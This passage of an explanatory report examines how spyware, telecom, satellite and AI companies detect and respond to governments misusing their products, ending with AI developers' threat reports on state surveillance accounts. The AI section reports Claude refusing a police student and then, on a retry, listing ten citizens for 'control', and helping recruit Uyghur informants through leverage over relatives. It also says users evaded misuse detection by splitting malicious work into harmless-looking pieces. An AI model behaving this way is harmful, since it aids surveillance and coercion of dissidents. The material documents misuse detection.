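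### The activists and the journalists

Italy acknowledged using Graphite against Casarini and Caccia, whom its agencies had been monitoring in an operation against people suspected of helping migrants enter the country illegally. The operation began with ordinary phone taps in 2020. Alfredo Mantovano, the government's undersecretary for intelligence, authorised the use of Graphite in September 2024, but COPASIR's report says the operation ended in May 2024, four months before. The earlier date may refer only to the interception of live calls, which requires approval from a senior prosecutor in Rome. The agencies needed only the government's authorisation to copy messages already stored on a phone. COPASIR recommended requiring the prosecutor's approval for this too.

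The committee concluded that the agencies had respected both the law and Paragon's contract. It accepted that the agencies had targeted the two men because of their possible role in irregular immigration, not as human rights activists. This reading weakens the contract's ban on targeting activists a lot, because an agency can nearly always give some other reason for watching one. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that the men dispute the justification. Paragon never had to decide whether it agreed with the committee, because the refusal it cited concerned only Cancellato.

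A third activist, David Yambio of Refugees in Libya, was also under surveillance, but the committee said the agencies had not used Graphite on him. Citizen Lab found signs of spyware on his phone but did not attribute them to a particular attacker.

The committee found no surveillance of Cancellato by the Italian agencies and doubted that anyone had proved his phone was infected. By then, Citizen Lab had found traces of Graphite on Casarini's and Caccia's phones but not on Cancellato's. It warned that Android logs are patchy and that the absence of traces did not rule out an infection.

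On 12 June, a week after the committee's report, Citizen Lab published evidence on two more journalists. It had "high confidence" that someone had used Graphite against Ciro Pellegrino, who runs Fanpage's Naples newsroom, and against a prominent European journalist who remained anonymous. The same iMessage account appeared in the logs of both iPhones. Spyware companies usually give each customer separate infrastructure, so Citizen Lab concluded that a single Paragon customer had targeted both. The committee had not examined Pellegrino's case.

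### What the prosecutors found

Prosecutors in Rome and Naples had more time and better technical help. Specialists from the Postal Police, which investigates cybercrime, worked with university professors to examine seven people's phones, according to Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026). In March 2026 the prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato and the two activists at the same time in late 2024. They suspected a single "infection campaign", according to Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida's *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm* (2026).

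The experts dated the three attacks to 01:17, 02:20 and 03:43 on 14 December, three days before WhatsApp fixed the flaw. They also gained access to AISI's Graphite servers, where the logs showed no link to the attack on Cancellato, according to Particle.news' *Forensic Report Finds Three Phones Hit in Single Night*.

These findings make Italian involvement more plausible than it looked in June 2025, but they don't establish it. The Italian government had admitted using Graphite against two of the three men, and someone attacked the third with the same product within two and a half hours. The simplest explanation is that one operator attacked all three. But AISI's log contradicts this if the operator was AISI and the log is complete. AISE had its own Graphite system, and a foreign customer might have been interested in some of the same people.

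In *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026), Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab asked why earlier official inquiries had not confirmed the hack. One reason is that COPASIR searched the agencies' records but left the examination of Cancellato's phone to others. Searching those records for his number could show whether an Italian agency had recorded an attack, but not whether someone else had carried one out.

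The prosecutors' experts confirmed only some of Citizen Lab's findings. They also examined Pellegrino's phone, but Particle.news reports traces only on the three Android phones. This does not refute Citizen Lab's iPhone findings, which relied on a different kind of evidence, but the finding about Pellegrino remains officially unconfirmed.

### What a refusal to cooperate justifies

Because Paragon acted on Italy's refusal, it did not have to prove misuse, which would have been hard for a company that said it could not see its customers' targets. It only had to show that it had made an offer and that Italy had refused it, and Italy agrees on both points.

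But an innocent agency might also have refused to open its logs. AISE used Graphite for counter-espionage, counter-terrorism, the search for fugitives and immigration cases, so its logs could reveal which suspected spies Italy was watching. Paragon's founders include a former Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, and a former commander of Unit 8200, and a counter-espionage service would be careless to let a company with such ties see its targets.

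The agencies' objection is less convincing if Paragon wanted to search for only one number. They already trusted the company enough to use its software in their most sensitive cases and to let its technicians in for maintenance. They could have proposed a narrower search, or asked Paragon to observe one without seeing the screen. Neither side has described any such negotiation.

The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Italy attacked Cancellato. It is a better reason to doubt that Paragon could enforce its ban on targeting journalists, because Italy held the only records that could reveal a breach. A supplier can reasonably leave a customer for that reason without accusing it of anything. Paragon's June statement came close to this position, whereas the February report of a breach implied that Paragon had evidence it has never published.

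A supplier can also use a customer's refusal as an excuse. If the contract does not describe the check in advance, a supplier in a scandal can demand access that no intelligence agency would grant, then leave and protect its reputation. Paragon had commercial reasons to distance itself from Italy quickly. In 2024 it had agreed a $2 million contract with the immigration agency ICE, which the US government reportedly suspended while it checked whether the deal complied with limits on federal use of spyware.

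A fair clause would specify who may search the log, what they may search for and how soon the customer must agree. It would also let the customer propose another inspector before losing the product. A customer that refused under those terms would have much less excuse.

### An inspector both sides could accept

Italy wanted the log checked by someone it could trust with secrets, while Paragon needed findings that would convince people outside the Italian government. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, met Italy's requirement. It could enter the agencies' offices and read classified files, and it approved its report unanimously. But it lacked the powers of a full parliamentary inquiry, and its report gives little detail on how it tested the log's integrity.

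The prosecutors' team came closer, with both technical expertise and legal authority. By March 2026 it had examined AISI's servers, so the secrecy of the logs evidently did not rule out outside inspection. The police unit on the team was still part of the state under suspicion, although the professors made the team somewhat more independent. The main drawback for a supplier is the delay. If Paragon had kept Italy suspended for a year, it would have lost much of the contract anyway, since AISI's was due to expire in November 2025.

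A contract could provide for a faster check, such as one by a security-cleared technical expert whom both sides choose before any dispute. Paragon would explain the log format and how to detect tampering. The expert would search the logs at the agency for the number and tell Paragon only whether it appeared and whether the records were intact. This would protect the other targets, but it would work only if the expert could inspect all of the customer's Graphite installations.

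After its inquiry into Pegasus, the European Parliament called in 2023 for an independent laboratory to examine victims' phones and for independent bodies to have access to the data needed to investigate abuses. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member who served on the inquiry, told Rijtano in 2026 that "nothing has been done".

### Paragon's own silence

After the June dispute, senior Paragon officials said they would cooperate with Italian magistrates if they received an official request, according to Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing*. Prosecutors sent formal requests through the Israeli authorities. The prosecutors were still waiting for answers in June 2026, according to Violante's *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (2026).

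Paragon may not be free to reply. TechCrunch's *Paragon is not collaborating with Italian authorities probing spyware attacks, report says* raises the possibility that the Israeli government intervened, and recalls a report that Israel seized documents from NSO to keep them out of an American lawsuit. The Israeli lawyer Eitay Mack said his government could compel companies to answer foreign courts but had never done so. Paragon dropped a customer for declining a check of its logs, and has not given investigators the help it publicly offered. If Citizen Lab is right about separate infrastructure, Paragon might be able to identify the customer behind the attacks on Pellegrino and the other journalist without opening any customer's logs.

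The dispute brought little visible change in Paragon's rules. In March 2026 The Guardian again reported that Paragon says it sells only to democracies and forbids the targeting of journalists and civil society. Italy's agencies lost the product but were not found to have misused it. COPASIR's *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026) says that the committee later asked about other journalists and some well-known figures in finance. The government replied that its agencies had acted lawfully.

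The committee also worried that WhatsApp's warnings could expose legitimate intelligence operations. In its 2025 report, it asked lawmakers to consider letting a public body check whether surveillance was lawful before a messaging company notifies the target. Such a rule might protect a real counter-terrorism operation, but it could also have let the state delay the warning to Cancellato that started the inquiry.

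## What telecom companies learn from the networks they run or equip

Paragon needed its Italian customers' help to find out whom they had targeted. A phone company that runs a network inside a country learns much more, because the government has to send it orders. Telenor, a Norwegian company that operated one of Myanmar's four mobile networks until 2022, says the usual orders are to block web addresses, shut down networks, distribute official information, hand over records of past calls and intercept calls as they happen (Telenor, 2025). The operator therefore knows which numbers the police are interested in, sometimes before the subscriber has come to any harm.

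A manufacturer that sells equipment to a network operator knows less than the operator about how the network is used. It knows what the equipment can do, but once the network is running, it hears about abuse mostly from reporters and activists. Its engineers may notice signs of abuse during repairs or updates if the customer lets them see the live system.

The operator's knowledge doesn't make it freer to act. It needs a licence from the government whose orders it might want to refuse, and that government's police can arrest its employees. It also has no government account to suspend, since most of its customers are ordinary people, who would lose their phone service if it withdrew. A manufacturer has fewer people at risk and can stop sales and repairs, but the equipment it has already sold keeps working. A satellite company has the most control, because it can change what a terminal does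 from another continent.

### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture of Finland's Nokia and Germany's Siemens, sold Iran mobile networks with a built-in lawful interception function, which copies a chosen subscriber's calls for the authorities. It also sold Iran a monitoring centre, where officials receive and analyse the copied calls. Company executive Barry French told the European Parliament in 2010 that two major operators, MCI and Irancell, had received the interception function and that MCI had also received a monitoring centre, DW reported.

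The company had a warning before the scandal. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fed contractor, cell phone maker sold spy system to Iran* summarises a press report from April 2009, in which human rights advocates and intelligence experts said the monitoring centre could help Iran target dissidents. A spokesman replied that the company provided such systems for use under each country's laws. Two months later, Iranians protested against the official presidential election result and the authorities cracked down. An American newspaper then linked the government's surveillance to the monitoring centre, according to DW's *Big Brother*.

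Nokia Siemens Networks said in its June 2009 statement, *Provision of Lawful Intercept capability in Iran*, that it had supplied equipment only for monitoring local voice calls, and nothing for inspecting or censoring web traffic. A BBC report, reposted by GreenNet as *Hi tech helps Iranian monitoring*, described a product that could also monitor text messages, instant messages and web traffic, but included the company's assurance that Iran used it only for local calls. According to a later press account, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nokia-Siemens rues Iran crackdown role*, the authorities also used the monitoring centre to track texts. Nokia Siemens knew what it had installed, but it did not run the centre and could hardly vouch for what officials did there.

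In September 2010, Nokia Siemens Networks answered questions from Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer and Nobel laureate. It said that "credible reports" of political repression had led it to halt all work on monitoring centres in Iran in 2009. It did not claim to have confirmed any particular case, so it acted on credible allegations, the lowest level of evidence. It also said that it had sold its monitoring business the same year and would no longer provide such centres to any country.

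According to GreenNet, this sale to the German investment firm Perusa took place in March 2009, three months before the protests. It therefore cannot have been a response to the crackdown, and it is unclear how much monitoring work the company still had left to halt. The sale also did not protect Iranian phone users, because MCI kept its monitoring centre and the business that had supplied it only changed owners.

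Politicians in the United States and Europe were angry with the supplier. Within weeks of the protests, US senators Chuck Schumer and Lindsey Graham planned a bill to bar companies from federal contracts until they stopped exporting sensitive technology to Iran (OpenNet Initiative, *Senators Want To Punish Nokia, Siemens Over Iran*, 2009). Congress included a similar ban in its Iran sanctions law the following year. The European Parliament criticised Nokia Siemens by name in a resolution quoted by the blog w-itnews (2010), and called for an immediate ban on exporting surveillance technology to Iran.

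In Nokia Siemens Networks' *Statement to the [European Parliament] Public Hearing*, French conceded that the company "should have understood the issues in Iran better in advance". But it rejected legal blame when Isa Saharkhiz, an imprisoned Iranian journalist, and his son sued it in the United States. Its *Response to lawsuit filed by Isa and Mehdi Saharkhiz* argues that the plaintiffs were blaming a supplier for the acts of the Iranian authorities, and that interception had become a standard feature of mobile networks because the United States and European countries insisted on it.

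That argument works better for the built-in function than for the monitoring centre. A manufacturer that refused to include interception could sell mobile networks in very few countries, and people without a network would lose a way to organise and get news out. But phone calls go through without a monitoring centre, so a manufacturer can refuse to supply one with little harm to the public. Nokia Siemens went on selling ordinary network equipment in Iran until December 2011, when it announced that it would take no new business there and gradually reduce its existing commitments. International sanctions were tightening by then, so this later step was closer to a market exit than to a finding of misuse.

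### Sandvine in Belarus and Egypt

Sandvine, a Canadian company owned by the American private equity firm Francisco Partners, sold equipment for deep packet inspection. An ordinary router reads only the address on each packet of internet data, but this equipment examines the packet more closely to identify the website or app, and can then slow or block the traffic. In August 2020 the authorities in Belarus blocked thousands of websites during protests over a disputed presidential election. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belarus* recounts that Bloomberg reported on 28 August that they had probably used Sandvine's technology. Belsat's *Sandvine terminates deal with Belarus citing human rights violations* says the equipment reached the country through a Russian reseller, Jet Infosystems. The state's National Traffic Exchange Center in Minsk operated it.

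Sandvine's managers initially defended the business. In early September, the chief technology officer, Alexander Haväng, told employees on a call that the company did not want to "play world police" and that each country should decide what people there may see online. Reporters obtained a recording of the call. US senators, human rights organisations and Belarusians living in the United States were criticising the company at the time.

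On 15 September, 18 days after the first report, Sandvine reversed its position. Its preliminary investigation indicated that someone had developed "custom code" and inserted it into the products to obstruct the flow of information during the election. Sandvine called this a human rights violation that had triggered the "automatic termination" of the licence agreement. It promised to sell nothing more in Belarus and denied having broken export controls or sanctions. Bloomberg (2020) reported more cautiously that the Belarusian authorities "may have" developed and inserted the code.

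An equipment maker can find code of this kind by examining its own product, which makes the code better evidence than a press report. The code also gave Sandvine a convenient explanation, because a company looks less responsible if somebody altered its product than if the product worked as designed. Ten days later, Sandvine (2020) said it had licensed the technology to keep the Belarusian internet free of malware and malicious sites. Equipment that can block malicious sites can also block a newspaper's site, so the customer may not have needed to alter it much.

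The automatic clause let Sandvine end the agreement without first negotiating or waiting for the customer to correct the breach. Gallager (2020), in *Sandvine cancels Belarus deal in wake of Internet shutdowns*, reported that the technology would remain usable in the short term after the termination. Sandvine withdrew software updates and technical help, and demanded that the traffic centre return the equipment. Because Sandvine had little control over machines it had to ask a government to return, the termination brought Belarusians no immediate benefit.

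Sandvine made much larger changes after the US government punished it over another customer. In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported that someone had used Sandvine equipment to target Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian opposition politician who planned to run for president. It said the equipment had redirected his phone to a site that would infect it with spyware. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its trade blacklist for supplying technology that the Egyptian government used for mass web monitoring and censorship.

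That September Sandvine announced that it was withdrawing from countries it did not consider democracies. It had already left 32 and was leaving another 24. The Commerce Department removed it from the blacklist in October 2024, citing these and other reforms. Criticism over Belarus had led Sandvine to end one customer's licence, but within eight months of losing access to American suppliers, it had changed its policy for dozens of countries. A rule based on the type of government does not cover misuse by democracies, and Sandvine's equipment may remain for years in networks in the countries it left.

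### Telenor and the junta's orders

Telenor entered Myanmar during the country's partial opening to democracy and came to serve about 18 million people there. The army seized power on 1 February 2021. Telenor had been publishing the orders it received from the authorities, but on 14 February it announced that it could no longer do so, and it later cited its employees' safety as the reason. In March it protested to the regulator when mobile data stopped working across the country.

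Telenor received 9 requests for customers' past records in 2014, 97 in 2020 and 153 in 2021, according to the *Final Statement* (2025) of the Norwegian National Contact Point, which examines complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Each request could cover several people. Telenor had complied with 86 percent of requests in 2019, but after the coup it complied with every request the junta made for past customer data.

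These records showed who had called whom, when, for how long and through which mast, but not what people said or wrote. Those details are enough to map a resistance network or locate someone in hiding. *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (Hasselgård and Nordahl, 2026), an article for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reports that Telenor also handed over names, addresses, identity numbers and last known locations. Telenor also blocked websites, social media and internet addresses on the junta's orders. According to NRK, the junta received data on about 1,300 customers, a figure Telenor did not dispute when the Contact Point gave it the opportunity.

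One of them was Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament who had joined the resistance. The authorities arrested him a few weeks after Telenor handed over his data, and later hanged him. The Contact Point could not establish whether Telenor's records had contributed to the harm in any individual case, because the junta could also get data from banks, apps and other companies. It thought the records had probably been "part of a puzzle".

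The evidence that Telenor knew the danger is stronger. Hasselgård and Nordahl write that internal documents show the company was fully aware it was putting customers' lives at risk. The Contact Point cites media reports that senior managers knew of the risks in particular cases. Telenor thus knew the names in advance, whereas Cellebrite and NSO Group usually learned about a victim afterward, if at all.

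Telenor also had a procedure that could in principle have stopped some of the requests. Its manual required staff to refer unusual or dangerous ones upward, as far as the chief executive. On 1 March 2021 Telenor announced that it was still demanding a written order for each request and checking its legal basis, necessity, proportionality and effect on human rights. It has since admitted that it never refused the junta, so although the checks may have documented the company's reasoning, they did not protect any customer's call records.

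### The interception demand and the decision to leave

The junta also wanted to listen to calls as they happened. Telenor had bought, installed and tested the necessary equipment and made it ready for use, but had not activated it. EU sanctions had covered such equipment since April 2018, and Norwegian rules since July 2018. The sanctions also covered the software updates needed to make it work.

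In September 2021 Telenor said that if it stayed, it would have to activate the interception equipment, which it considered unacceptable. It said the interception demand was a key reason for selling. Telenor therefore sold because of a future order that would have broken sanctions, not because of the abuse of call records that was already under way.

Telenor says it never activated the interception equipment despite considerable pressure from the army, which complicates its claim that it had no choice about the records. But interception was easier to resist. An operator can delay a technical project for months by pointing to missing software, whereas a clerk can find one person's call records quickly, so officers will notice a refusal at once. Telenor has also conceded that it would probably have turned the equipment on if the military had threatened its employees.

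The company considered three ways to leave:

- **Return the licence to the government.** Telenor's head of Asia, Jørgen Rostrup, argued that local law would still have required it to keep the data. Myanmar Now's *No good alternatives to sale of Myanmar operation, says Telenor* reports that the law sets a storage period of five years.
- **Switch the network off abruptly.** This would have ended the junta's use of the live network, but customers, hospitals and banks would have lost their connections, and the staff would have had to face the army's reaction.
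- **Sell the business.** The network would stay on and the employees would keep their jobs, but the buyer would get the customers' records.

Telenor chose to sell, and on 8 July 2021 it announced that M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, would pay $105 million, $55 million of it over the following five years. Telenor argued that the sale would preserve a fourth operator independent of the military regime.

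By November this argument was failing, because the junta wanted a local company to hold the majority. Shwe Byain Phyu Group, which was publicly known to have close ties to the military, emerged as the partner. Telenor investigated the group's integrity, including sanctions and human rights, but had no contact with it. Telenor concluded that selling was still the only option and completed the sale on 25 March 2022.

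The junta had most of the leverage by then. Unlike a cloud company, Telenor needed the government's permission to stop serving its customers, and the authorities barred some of its employees from leaving the country while its application was pending.

### What Telenor left behind

On 27 July 2021, before the sale was complete, 474 civil society groups in Myanmar complained to the Contact Point through SOMO, a Dutch research organisation. They argued that Telenor had not done enough to protect its customers from the consequences of the sale. The call records would stay with the business, and once the new owners took over, Telenor could no longer object to how anyone used them.

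Telenor replied that it could not ask its staff to destroy the records. Its *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data and break the law* cited employees' legal duty to store data and the danger of defying the military. The company told the Contact Point that the data centre was in an area under martial law, where employees who deleted data could face execution without trial. Deletion would also have taken time, and the military would probably have noticed before it was finished.

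This is a convincing reason not to delete the data in 2022. Selling the interception equipment with the business is harder to excuse, because Telenor had refused to activate it and called activation unacceptable. If Telenor had never installed the equipment, it would have had none to leave behind. The Contact Point also knew of no human rights conditions in Telenor's contract with M1. M1 had only expressed orally an ambition to continue Telenor's work.

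A study of Myanmar's digital services, which Telenor funded as part of the mediation, concluded in 2024 that people should assume interception was probably active on all four mobile networks. Telenor's exit therefore seems to have left phone users less safe. An owner close to the army had replaced a foreign company that would not switch on live interception, and customers who changed operators could not take their old records with them.

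An earlier exit plan might have reduced the harm. A consultancy told Telenor in January 2021 that the government's demands had become more severe, but the coup came before the company could act on the report. The Contact Point found that Telenor had never planned for full military rule or for leaving. In November 2021, Telenor assessed how abandoning the business or its insolvency would affect human rights, but it did not include the sale it was arranging in that assessment.

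The complainants wanted Telenor to tell customers what data it held about them and help them protect themselves. This would not have kept the data from the junta, but an activist who knew the records went back years could have moved or warned the people in the call log. Telenor says it ran programmes on internet safety, but the Contact Point found no indication that they dealt with the misuse of call records.

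### Telenor's defence and the cases in Norway

In December 2025 the Contact Point concluded that Telenor had not matched its human rights checks to the severity of the risks. It objected that Telenor had always put its employees' safety first, without weighing it in each case against the danger to customers. It recommended that Telenor help fund a relief scheme for people at risk from their digital records. Telenor and the complainants had failed to agree on this in mediation. The complainants had proposed $180 million, or $10 per former customer, for measures including emergency grants and safer ways to communicate. Telenor thought the scheme should only teach people about digital risks.

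Telenor (2025) replied that an employer cannot give instructions that put workers' lives at direct risk. It added that the Contact Point had overlooked critical facts that Telenor considered too dangerous to disclose. The Contact Point had said it could accept only material it could share with the complainants, so it never saw some of the security assessments on which Telenor's defence depends.

Telenor has the better argument about refusals. A manager in Oslo could not safely order a clerk in Yangon to refuse a soldier, and the clerk could hardly have consented freely to the risk. The Contact Point did not suggest that staff should have refused every order, but it doubted that the danger to employees always ruled out every other measure to protect customers, and it found no sign that Telenor had looked for any. One such measure would have been confidential warnings through civil society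 groups, although a leaked warning could also have endangered the employees.

The dispute has since moved to the police and the courts. On 15 September 2026 investigators raided Telenor's headquarters. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken* reports that the authorities formally named the company as a suspect, a step short of an indictment, on two counts. One is complicity in crimes against humanity, for repeatedly giving the regime customers' records between the coup and the sale. The other is a breach of sanctions, because the business it sold included surveillance equipment and the foreign ministry had not authorised the transfer. Telenor may therefore have broken the law through a sale intended to avoid complicity.

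No individuals are under investigation. Telenor promised to cooperate and repeated that it "had no real choice", according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Norway's security police had earlier found no reasonable basis to investigate the sanctions complaints, but the prosecuting authority sent the matter back. Seglsten (2026), in *Tror etterforskningen av Telenor Myanmar kan ta flere år*, quotes a legal expert who expects the investigation to take years. The article compares it with the case of the oil company Lundin, which was reported for complicity in war crimes in 2010 and was still awaiting a verdict in 2026.

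Former customers are also suing Telenor. In April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit, filed a class action on behalf of 1,253 people, seeking about 100,000 kroner (some €9,000) for each. The most prominent claimant is the artist Thazin Nyunt Aung, Phyo Zeya Thaw's widow. DVB's *Telenor faces lawsuit over claims it exposed Myanmar customers’ data* (2026) reports that Telenor thought the claim unlikely to succeed. In September the Asker and Bærum District Court allowed the case to proceed as a class action, and by 18 October Telenor had appealed. The court has not yet ruled on whether Telenor owes anyone compensation.

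The Norwegian state owns 53.97 percent of Telenor. Digi.no's *Listhaug ber regjeringen svare etter Telenor-siktelse* reports that the government has repeatedly refused to let a parliamentary committee see its communications with the company about Myanmar. The committee opened an inquiry in December 2025 and in April 2026 asked the Auditor General to investigate. If ministers advised Telenor on the orders or the sale, the government was involved in decisions that Norwegian police are now investigating.

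### Starlink and military use in Ukraine

SpaceX, the American company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service, restricted how Ukraine's armed forces could use it without accusing them of abuse. Ukrainian troops began to depend on Starlink soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. SpaceX has to know roughly where each terminal is to serve it, so it can exclude an area from coverage. It can also tell when a terminal is probably on a drone from how the terminal moves. SpaceX gets this evidence from running the service, without needing an informant or a laboratory.

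In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on SpaceX's Starlink service and lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson, the biographer of SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn the coverage off. Isaacson corrected this after Musk said the area had never had coverage and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

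Refusing a new service is a smaller step than ending an existing one, since the customer loses nothing it had. But the Ukrainian crews learned the limits of the service during an operation. In 2025 Reuters reported that, in the same month as that operation, Musk had also ordered engineers to cut existing coverage in parts of southern Ukraine where Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

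In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that the company had never intended Starlink to be "weaponized" and had acted to limit its use for controlling drones. She accepted that soldiers would use it to communicate. The distinction is hard to apply, since a unit can send a target's coordinates over the same connection it uses to call for an ambulance.

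The Pentagon responded by contracting with SpaceX for Starlink services in Ukraine, which it confirmed in June 2023. The New York Times reported that the deal let the Pentagon decide where several hundred new terminals would work. That September, US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available when it relied on them. SpaceX also offers a military version of the service, Starshield.

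These arrangements limited Musk's discretion but did not give Ukraine control. On the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted Starshield on Ukrainian drones to speeds of up to 100 miles an hour, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). This made it unusable on jet-powered and other fast drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said the armed forces had received no warning and the change had disrupted several missions. He thought the change was connected to "the current political situation".

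Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) states that SpaceX acted at the White House's request. Katola's *New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions* (2026) presents this only as a suggestion by Serhii Sternenko, an activist and former adviser to the defence ministry. The suggestion is plausible because Kyiv had treated Washington as the authority over its use of Starlink. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry had asked for American approval, along with more than $1 billion in funding, to use the service over Russia.

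If the White House did make the request, the October limit was a foreign policy decision that SpaceX carried out, unlike the 2022 refusal, which Musk has described as his own decision. In either case, Ukrainian drone crews had little protection, because the restriction took effect at once and left them no time to change their plans or move to another system. Musk's fear of escalation in 2022 may have been reasonable, but an army that loses its connection during an attack can lose soldiers as well as equipment. Announcing the speed limit a few weeks ahead would have let commanders redesign missions around it, though it would also have given Russia time to prepare if the news leaked.

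## Usage records: AI developers and state surveillance accounts

SpaceX can tell from a terminal's speed that it is probably on a drone, but not what the crew wants to do. A company that hosts an AI model on its own servers can often find out what its users want to do, because they have to explain it to the model. The company can examine their instructions (called prompts), the files they upload and the model's answers, unless the customer has an arrangement that hides them.

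Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what the company found in usage records. Anthropic linked some users of its AI model, Claude, to security agencies in Mali, China and Iran. Its usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, and it banned the accounts in every surveillance case it described.

### Finding the accounts and the people behind them

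Anthropic trains its detection systems to notice tasks typical of covert operations, such as planning a propaganda campaign and choosing its targets. A single prompt is often weak evidence of misuse. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour, which users can make harder to see by dividing up their work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but was less reliable when the developer split the project into harmless-looking pieces.

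Some investigations begin with a tip. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI shared information about repeat offenders, which led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya.

Investigators then look for other accounts with the same network connections or working methods. In one Chinese case, two users connected through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. That would be weak evidence on its own, because strangers share such services.

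Users often supply the best evidence of who they work for. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, then told it where they worked and what their jobs were. A user in China disclosed that they were an information security officer for the state. OpenAI has also relied on language and working hours, which point to a user's country but not their employer. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who posed as a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China and mostly kept mainland business hours.

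Users' prompts can also be misleading about who they work for. One user told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, but a private contractor who wanted to sell reports to officials might write the same prompt. Anthropic concluded that this user was probably a contractor.

Anthropic grades some of its conclusions as low, medium or high confidence and introduces others with "likely" or "we believe". A grade may cover only part of a conclusion. In a case involving Uyghurs in Syria, Anthropic states without a grade that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government, and applies "low confidence" only to its conclusion that the user was a contractor for state security rather than one of its officers.

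Anthropic can ban an account without settling any of this, because it has its own record of the misuse in the conversations and its rules are the same whoever the user works for. It also does not offer Claude in China or Iran, so it can ban users there for their location alone.

### Mali's interception system

A single Claude subscriber used the model to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance system in Mali. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service, ANSE. The system, called Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN.

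The conversations contained unusually direct evidence of the system's purpose. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The component of Lakana 360 that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number originally required a warrant. The revised design turned this requirement off by default and let the agency keep the data indefinitely. Anthropic could therefore see someone removing a legal safeguard, whereas NSO can learn from its audit log which phone an agency attacked but not why.

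Anthropic could not see how ANSE used the finished product. It cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch on Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but does not connect any of those cases to Lakana 360.

The ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but left the surveillance system running. ANSE had Lakana 360 on its own premises with AI models that ran locally, which is why the ban did not affect it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* says the government "ultimately" deployed the platform with other models, which could suggest that it switched because of the ban, but Anthropic does not say that it did.

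Anthropic gives no date for this ban. It places its surveillance cases as a group between January and July 2026 and gives the month for only one ban, which was in June.

### Chinese dossiers and lists of people to "control"

Anthropic describes four surveillance operations based in China, with varying confidence about who ran them.

| Work done with Claude | Suspected users | Anthropic's confidence |
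|---|---|---|
| Dossiers on religious leaders | An intelligence operation aligned with the government | "We believe" |
| Monitoring of dissidents and petitioners | A city cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau | "We believe" for the police unit, no grade for the others |
| Tracking and recruitment aimed at Uyghurs in Syria | A contractor for state security | Low |
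| Briefings on public opinion | A contractor for government clients | Medium |

The religious affairs office compiled files on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Its templates called for each person's scandals and anything that would give officials leverage over them. Anthropic writes that the office once had many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Usage records are good evidence that the office compiled the files, but weaker evidence of how many people it used to employ.

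The police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused. When the student tried again, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning, or monitoring their movements and communications. Anthropic does not report that the police acted on the list, and it may have been a student exercise.

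The evidence of official use is stronger for the other two users in that operation. The cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database, which an outsider could hardly have done. The state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and turned its method into a manual. It also asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

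A user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude helped choose people under financial stress, drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The user also singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage, which supports a link to the state. Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation.

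Anthropic banned the accounts in all four operations. It now looks for signs of the same users returning, but does not say whether any have.

### Iran's case files and a surveillance vendor

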